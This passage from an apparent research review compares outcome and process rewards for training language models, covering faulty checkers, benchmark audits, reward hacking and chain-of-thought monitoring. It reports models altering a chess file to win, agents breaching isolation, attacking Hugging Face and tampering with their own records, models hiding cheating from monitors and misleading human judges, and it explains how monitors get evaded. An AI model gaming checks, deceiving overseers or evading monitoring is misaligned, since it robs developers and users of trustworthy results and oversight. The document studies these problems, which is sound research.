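A weak model can also learn the wrong approach. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a problem in which the right approach always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it half the time. If the model initially chooses the right approach often enough, it learns that approach. Otherwise, training can make the wrong approach more common, even though the outcome check is always accurate.

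### When step feedback reaches further

Feedback on steps can help a model learn a solution when outcome rewards alone would not. For example, a solution might have three unusual steps, each of which the model takes one time in a hundred. The whole solution appears once in a million attempts, so outcome supervision will probably never reward it. But the first step appears in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If a judge approves that step and training raises its probability to a half, the first two steps appear together in about 8% of groups. The judge can then reward the second step, and later the third, until complete solutions are common enough for outcome rewards to continue the training.

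In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove, for a simplified language model, that outcome training is efficient on problems the base model already has a reasonable chance of solving. On other problems, the number of rewards needed can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. If a checker reports after each token whether the response is right so far, the number grows only in proportion to the length. For example, if each of 20 tokens has ten options, a random guess at the whole response is right once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, but guessing one token at a time with a checker takes at most 200 tries.

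This result reverses the claim's ranking of the two methods, because with step rewards a model can reach solutions that it practically can't with outcome rewards. The proof assumes that each problem has a single correct response and that the checker never makes mistakes, so it doesn't account for the risk that a human judge will reject a good but unfamiliar solution.

But a human judge only has to approve each good step more often than the model's usual alternatives, and even occasional help could make a large difference. *MInTRL* (2026) calculates that if three corrections within an attempt each supply a choice the model would make only one time in a hundred, the model can learn from correct solutions up to a million times rarer than it could without them. A person could supply such corrections on a few problems, and the developer could then return to outcome rewards, much as Sun and colleagues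 dropped partial credit once the model had begun to succeed.

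## How people limit outcome rewards by choosing what counts as success

Even a model that could write every good solution would learn only from those that pass the outcome check. The claim's fourth assumption is that C, the set of solutions that pass, is the same as S, the set of good solutions. But people write the answer key, test suite or rating guide, usually before seeing any of the model's solutions. They have to foresee what a good solution might look like and how a bad one might pass, so outcome supervision depends on human foresight too.

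### Good solutions that fail

In one mathematics problem, each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four do. The answer key gives 448/15625. A model that answers with the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, gets no reward if the checker accepts only fractions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers to a set of 500 problems and wrongly accepted none. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks, one of which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to differences in language, format and notation.

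These rejections do limited harm, because a model can learn to write fractions without giving up any way of solving the problem. In programming, a rejection can rule out a whole approach. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer wrote but which doesn't appear in the task description. A working solution fails if it has no function by that name. Whoever wrote the tests had one solution in mind, like a judge of steps who expects running totals and rejects the pairing of 1 with 100.

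OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the reviewed problems enforced implementation details, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the description left out. The rate for the full benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, but the faulty problems in this sample alone are about 16% of the benchmark.

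Experts also make mistakes in answer keys. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the research group corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. If a key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no reward, and one that makes the same mistake as the key's author gets the full reward.

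### Bad solutions that pass

A test suite misses a bug if none of its inputs expose it. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured success fell by up to 28.9%. Checks by a language model are often lenient too. On the 500 mathematics problems where the rule-based checker wrongly accepted no answers, a language model wrongly accepted 168.

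A program can also pass every sensible test and still not be what people want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI. It found that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

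The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes they saw, although the projects had accepted all of these in the past. METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness, but the rejections still suggest that S has no sharp boundary in programming. Someone who needs a bug fixed by tonight may be happy with clumsy code that a maintainer, who has to work with it for years, would reject, and better tests can't resolve that disagreement.

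METR also looked at changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on only 1 of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two checked different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular solutions that had failed, most of which were wrong.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by the company Datacurve of SWE-Bench Pro, a later set of longer tasks. The audit found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. These figures may be inaccurate, because a language model decided which solutions were correct and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark.

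### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A check can make many mistakes without ruining the training. Let ρ⁻ be the share of right answers it rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is what the model learns from:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, J is 0.85. Right answers still earn far more than wrong ones, so the main effect is that the model learns more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Reversed rewards hurt other models more, and one model's performance collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

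Checker mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. A model trained with this checker was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because using it no longer brought enough reward compared with solving the problem.

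Wrongful rejections can also follow a pattern. If only the original programmer's design can pass the tests, training makes every other design rarer, including better ones. This is the claim's objection to process supervision, and it applies equally to an outcome check whose author could imagine only one kind of solution.

### Why the same freedom leads to discoveries and to cheating

In an experiment TIME reported in February 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. When OpenAI's o1-preview was losing one game, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the file that recorded the position, which made Stockfish resign. People had not foreseen AlphaGo's move 37 either, but AlphaGo could make only legal moves, so any surprising way it found to win was a good one. The language models could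 also act outside the game, so winning did not guarantee that they had played well.

An outcome reward cannot distinguish an unforeseen solution from an unforeseen exploit. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. One solves it in a way the developer did not foresee, one tricks the checker, and the other 14 fail. Under GRPO, the first two both get an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces them equally. The developer could make the checker reject anything unfamiliar, but that would also reject the real solution.

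Over a whole training run, a trick that fools the checker may well earn more reward than a mathematical idea. The idea helps only with the few problems it fits, whereas the trick may work on every problem with the same kind of check. The trick's advantage is larger on harder problems, where a discovery would also be worth most. If the model solves a problem honestly once in a thousand attempts and tricks the checker once in a hundred, the trick earns ten of every eleven rewards.

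*Steering RL Training* describes a small controlled example in which a model with 4 billion parameters trained on programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. Although nobody told it to cheat, the model learned to exploit the loophole within about 100 updates in every run, and then did so 79% of the time.

### How often models cheated in late 2026

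Cheating rates differ widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives results from the security startup Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

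The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and that the next most honest model cheated 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These figures don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the testers chose situations in which a model could cheat.

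Gray Swan says that models often learn reward hacking in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task. The lowest rates it reports suggest that such training doesn't always produce a model that cheats often, but they don't show whether better checks, separate safety training or something else kept the rates low. Even a rate of 0.8% may be too high for an agent that has many chances to cheat every day, and Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

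A model that cheats on an evaluation can cause serious harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

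Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that the evaluation's builders had unintentionally made impossible. Only exploits can pass the check on such a task. The agents also worried about a check on how they had reached their answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place. Because the attack took place during an evaluation, it shows what the trained models did but not which rewards had made that behavior likely.

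Impossible tasks could do similar damage in training, because cheating would be the only behaviour they rewarded. A test that rejects all correct solutions wastes computing power, and it also trains the model to cheat if the model can find some other way to pass.

### Learning to follow the grader

Training can also make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to distinguish between the two.

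They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wanted honesty. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to succeed. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

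| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar result.

To test whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against one another. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader whenever it was one of the two authorities. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore an unlikely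 explanation, although the trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

The experiment covers one model's training run and mostly programming tasks, but it helps explain why errors in a check matter more for capable models. A model that has learned only to solve problems might never notice a gap between C and S. One that has learned to work out what the grader rewards will look for what passes, and may find the gap even if it never encountered it in training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

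### When people judge the result

For an essay, a legal opinion or a business plan, the outcome check is often a person's judgment of the finished work. The reward then depends on whether the work convinces that person. A model can earn a higher reward by improving the work or by making its faults harder to notice, and hiding the faults may be easier.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, before and after ordinary training on human preferences. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about long passages and 18% on programming problems, although nobody had trained the model to mislead them. With more time, the judges would probably have caught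 more of the errors, but a developer who needs many thousands of judgements can't spend hours on each one.

Developers often use language models as judges instead, which can fail in ways no person would. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same empty opening phrase because the judge tended to accept it. In another experiment, half of the runs on a set of math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

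Silver and Sutton would rather have people report results than judge actions in advance. This helps when people can feel the result, as someone with a headache can tell whether it has gone. But a person who has followed a model's investment advice for a month may be delighted with it even if it will eventually ruin them financially.

### Results that come too late or never

Some goals that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as better health and less global warming, take years or decades to reach. For quicker feedback, they propose rewards based on measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep, exam results and carbon dioxide levels in the air.

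Rewarding an early sign of success relies on a human prediction that the sign will lead to the desired outcome. For example, people might reward a lower resting heart rate because they expect it to lead to a longer or healthier life, as it often does. But some drugs also slow the heart, and a model could earn the reward by recommending them to healthy people without improving anyone's health. A simulator can also provide results sooner, for instance when a model designs a new material, but it includes only the effects its builders knew about and chose to model. A model rewarded for simulated strength might find a material that is brittle in a way the simulator doesn't model.

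Long-range policy is also hard to reward by outcome. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but a country can't try 16 pension systems from the same starting point and see which works best after forty years. It adopts one, and much else changes in the meantime, so people have to judge how much of the result the policy caused. A developer who wants to train on such problems must reward either a short-term measure or someone's opinion of the plan, and both rewards are limited by what people can foresee.

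### Repairing the check

Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that a faulty check is a temporary problem, because when a model finds an exploit, the developer closes it and continues training. Silver and Sutton go further and propose a reward that adapts to its user. A neural network would combine measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. If someone asks for help with fitness, the reward might at first depend mostly on their step count. If they then complain of exhaustion, the network would give more weight to sleep. A small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

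This reply is partly convincing, because people don't have to imagine every exploit in advance if they can recognise one when they see it, just as they can recognise good steps they wouldn't have thought of. AI also makes faults easier to find. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, agents inspected the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, ran the tests and studied failed attempts before people made the final decision.

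But repairs can take a long time and introduce new faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark, having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping only 500. It later found faults in those 500 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation when an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote additional tests to catch wrong solutions, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. A check can also become less reliable as the model improves. One checker that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

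Steven Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that if user feedback ultimately determines the reward, a sufficiently capable system can gain by controlling the feedback. It might flatter, deceive or pressure the user, and the reward would then adapt to the manipulation. Byrnes also argues that the usual cycle of spotting bad behaviour and changing the reward works only with systems that can't hide the behaviour or prevent the change. A system that understands the cycle has a reason to behave well until it can do both.

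The evidence from o3 supports both sides. The late version broke its promise in only 9% of runs when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so changing what a model expects to be rewarded for can greatly improve its behaviour. But the improvement depended on what the model believed about the grader. If it believed that pleasing the user mattered more than helping, or that nobody was checking, the same tendency to act on those beliefs could work against the user.

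Byrnes writes about future systems that learn mostly by reinforcement learning and are far more capable than those of 2025. His objection hardly matters for a mathematics checker that rejects decimals, because the developer can correct the checker and the model cannot interfere. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation came closer to the situation he describes. METR found that they had tried to tamper with the records of their own work, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records it evaluated. People still discovered the attack and could respond to it. If nobody discovered an exploit, the developer would not know to repair it, and satisfied users would have no reason to complain.

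## Reading a model's reasoning without rewarding it

A developer who reads a model's chain of thought may find an exploit before any user complains. If nobody turns that reading into a reward, the model learns from M ∩ C, the solutions it can write that pass the outcome check, just as it would if nobody were reading. H, what the judge would approve, has no effect on training. People can monitor only reasoning they understand, but it doesn't follow that a method that relies on monitoring can't go beyond human understanding. People sometimes draw that conclusion when they confuse monitoring with process supervision.

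When a model adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, an overseer who expects running totals may think it has made a mistake. If the overseer only reads the reasoning and doesn't reward or penalise it, the solution still earns the full reward, and the overseer can study it, ask a colleague or ignore it. Human ability then limits how much of the model's behaviour people notice and understand, but not what the model finds. Exploits also earn reward until someone notices them and repairs the check.

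Reading a model's reasoning can affect training indirectly, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the ways. If the people who rate answers also see the reasoning, they may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning, and a reward model will learn that preference. If a developer finds exploits by reading and repairs the tasks that allowed them, the exploits that survive from one training run to the next will tend to be those that models don't mention. Developers might also go back to an earlier version of a model because its reasoning was easier to follow. They would then lose whatever the later version had learned, which would bring back a human limit.

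### What the reasoning gives away

A model's chain of thought often shows whether a program that returns a fixed number is an exploit, a placeholder or a sensible simplification, which may not be clear from the code alone. Korbak and colleagues report that models about to exploit a flaw in their reward have written things like "Let's hack". Outcome training does not directly penalize such remarks, because the reward depends only on the result.

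In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a less capable language model to read the reasoning of a stronger one. Later researchers rely on this work as a main source for two findings. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch misbehaviour better than one that sees only actions or outputs. But if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the stronger model can learn to satisfy the monitor, and its reasoning becomes a worse guide to what it does.

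In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They selected a version that often failed hidden tests without revealing this in its reasoning. It cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. Because the researchers picked this version for its concealment, the result shows that such training can produce a model like this, but not that it usually does.

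### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts unintentionally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

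If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions of hacking, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google still uses what its monitors find to repair training environments. But according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's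 *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training against the monitors or using their output as a training signal.

### Penalising a thought and rewarding a step

A model can avoid a penalty on a stated intention by giving up the intention or by no longer stating it. No longer stating it is usually easier, and the model keeps the reward for passing the check. Suppose two of 16 attempts in a group cheat openly, two cheat silently and the other 12 fail. Without a penalty, all four cheating attempts earn 1. If a penalty cancels the reward for open cheating, only the two silent attempts earn 1. GRPO then gives each of them an advantage of 2.65 and gives each open attempt −0.38, the same as the failures. The update makes silent cheating more likely and open cheating less likely.

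Rewarding correct steps works differently, because the model has to write a step that the judge accepts and can't earn the reward by leaving things out. Google's result is therefore evidence against penalising stated thoughts, which is one form of process supervision, but it provides little evidence about rewarding sound mathematics. *FaithRL*, a method from Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), even discourages omissions by penalising steps that nothing earlier supports, while keeping the credit for valid partial work. Across several models and benchmarks, it reduced made-up claims and maintained or improved accuracy. In that work, "faithful" means well supported, so the result doesn't show that the models disclosed their motives.

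Some ways of scoring steps reward a model for leaving out its doubts. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, so a solution with three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 rises from about 0.17 to 0.86 if the model omits the doubtful step and the other scores stay the same. A careful judge would lower the next step's score because it no longer follows from what came before, but a careless one would teach the model to hide its weakest step. The same can happen if a judge treats "I will write in the expected answer" like any other bad step, because this penalizes the model for stating a thought, even if the developer calls it something else.

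Rewards for good reasoning can also fail without concealment. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a 2026 study of models that handle images and text, gave credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning was consistent with it. During training, the models came to rely on shortcuts and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

### When the reasoning is worth reading

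Reading a model's reasoning helps most when the model has to write that reasoning out to do the task. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. A model can multiply 7 by 8 without writing anything down, but it probably can't plan a long cyberattack that way.

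Some of the reasoning for a hard task must appear in the text, but the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to work out silently, so someone reading the text could miss it. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. An agent with access to a company's payments, for example, might cause serious harm with one bad decision.

If a model could do a task without writing down its reasoning, the reader depends on the model's tendency to write it honestly. Models differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Mowshowitz interprets Google's report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but does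 worse on hard tasks when it does so. We would expect this if hard tasks need the written reasoning.

The text must also stay legible. Models learn in pretraining to use words roughly as people do, but an outcome reward does nothing to preserve that usage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was a mild loss of legibility because a bilingual reader could still follow it. Researchers are also experimenting with architectures that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which would leave much less text to read.

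Even rewarding a model for brevity can remove reasoning that a reader needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach right answers with shorter reasoning. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 updates, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader test. These losses are small, but they occurred even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

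### What outcome-only training preserves

An outcome reward removes one incentive to hide reasoning, but it doesn't make a model rely on what it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the probability is 0.9 before the first line and 0.9 after the last, the reasoning probably made no difference. To test whether the reasoning was sufficient for a reader, they removed the answer from it and asked a second model to work the answer out, with and without the original question. They counted the reasoning as sufficient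 if the two answers agreed.

The importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, which worked about 5 points better than reasoning on puzzles where both measures ended low. Where at least one measure was high, reasoning did 18 points better. So the reasoning became empty mostly where the model did not need it, which supports Korbak and colleagues' emphasis on necessity.

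Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models through 800 updates of outcome training. They put hints into test questions and had a larger model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects by the share of uninfluenced ones that it clears, so detecting 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72. The score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 during the first 300 updates, depending on the training data. Over the next 500, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. The early figures use the highest score within that period, so they somewhat overstate the early gains.

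The choice of training problems affected how informative the reasoning was more than how capable the models became. Training models to follow detailed instructions helped most, even when it came after other training. Training one of the models on science questions made its reasoning less informative on programming tests. The gains came mainly from a narrower range of responses and more attention to the question, and the answers did not depend more on the reasoning.

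Xiong and colleagues also found that harder test questions gave lower scores, which weakens the argument from necessity. A hard question forces the model to write more of its reasoning, but a reader may still miss the one hint that mattered in a long text. Outcome-only training can therefore preserve useful reasoning, and often improves it for a while, but not dependably. Both studies got their main results from models with at most a few billion parameters. Mowshowitz describes the reasoning of Argon, a much larger model, as readable by default.

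### Rewards that make reasoning more informative

Developers may be able to improve a model's reasoning without judging which thoughts are acceptable. Yu and colleagues added a reward for important or sufficient reasoning to the outcome reward. The reasoning improved on these measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is process supervision, but it doesn't require a person to approve the method. A strange solution can earn the extra reward if the reasoning leads clearly to the answer.

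Anwar and colleagues used a related idea to repair the model that had learned to hide its cheating. For each attempt, they compared the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning the model had sampled for the same problem. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, a reader can learn a lot about the output from the reasoning, but if both are 0.3, the reasoning is uninformative. The model received a higher reward for more informative reasoning, and the training used no monitor. The full method also limited how far the output could change after a given piece of reasoning, so that the model could not easily turn ordinary words into a private code.

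| Version of the model | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that truly solve the problem | Cheats the monitor catches | Other attempts it flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, and the rest from it cheating more openly. The monitor still missed more than six in ten of the remaining cheats.

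### Whether AI readers move the human limit

Nobody can read the millions of attempts in a training run, so most monitors are language models. They greatly increase how much reasoning gets read, but people still have to deal with what they flag. Suppose a monitor with the error rates in the last row of the table reads 100,000 attempts, of which 1,000 are cheats. It catches 374 of them and raises about 3,900 false alarms, so only one flag in eleven points to a real cheat. With the rates in the row above that, it would catch 545 cheats but raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. A second AI reader could sort the flags, but then people would see even less of the evidence.

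AI readers also depend on what people think to ask them to look for. Anwar and colleagues point out that overseers often can't anticipate which behaviours will matter. A monitor told to look for altered tests may miss a model that is collecting passwords. A broader instruction, such as to report anything suspicious, leaves the monitor to judge what is suspicious, and it may have no more information about a new kind of exploit than its developers do.

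So AI readers extend the human limit by showing people passages that they can understand but would never have found. But they obscure that limit if a developer takes the absence of flags as evidence that nothing is wrong. In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the monitor flagged few attempts because the model had learned what not to write. To measure how much a monitor misses, Korbak and colleagues suggest having a red team, a group that plays the adversary, try to get misbehaviour past it. The resulting miss rate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the red team tried.
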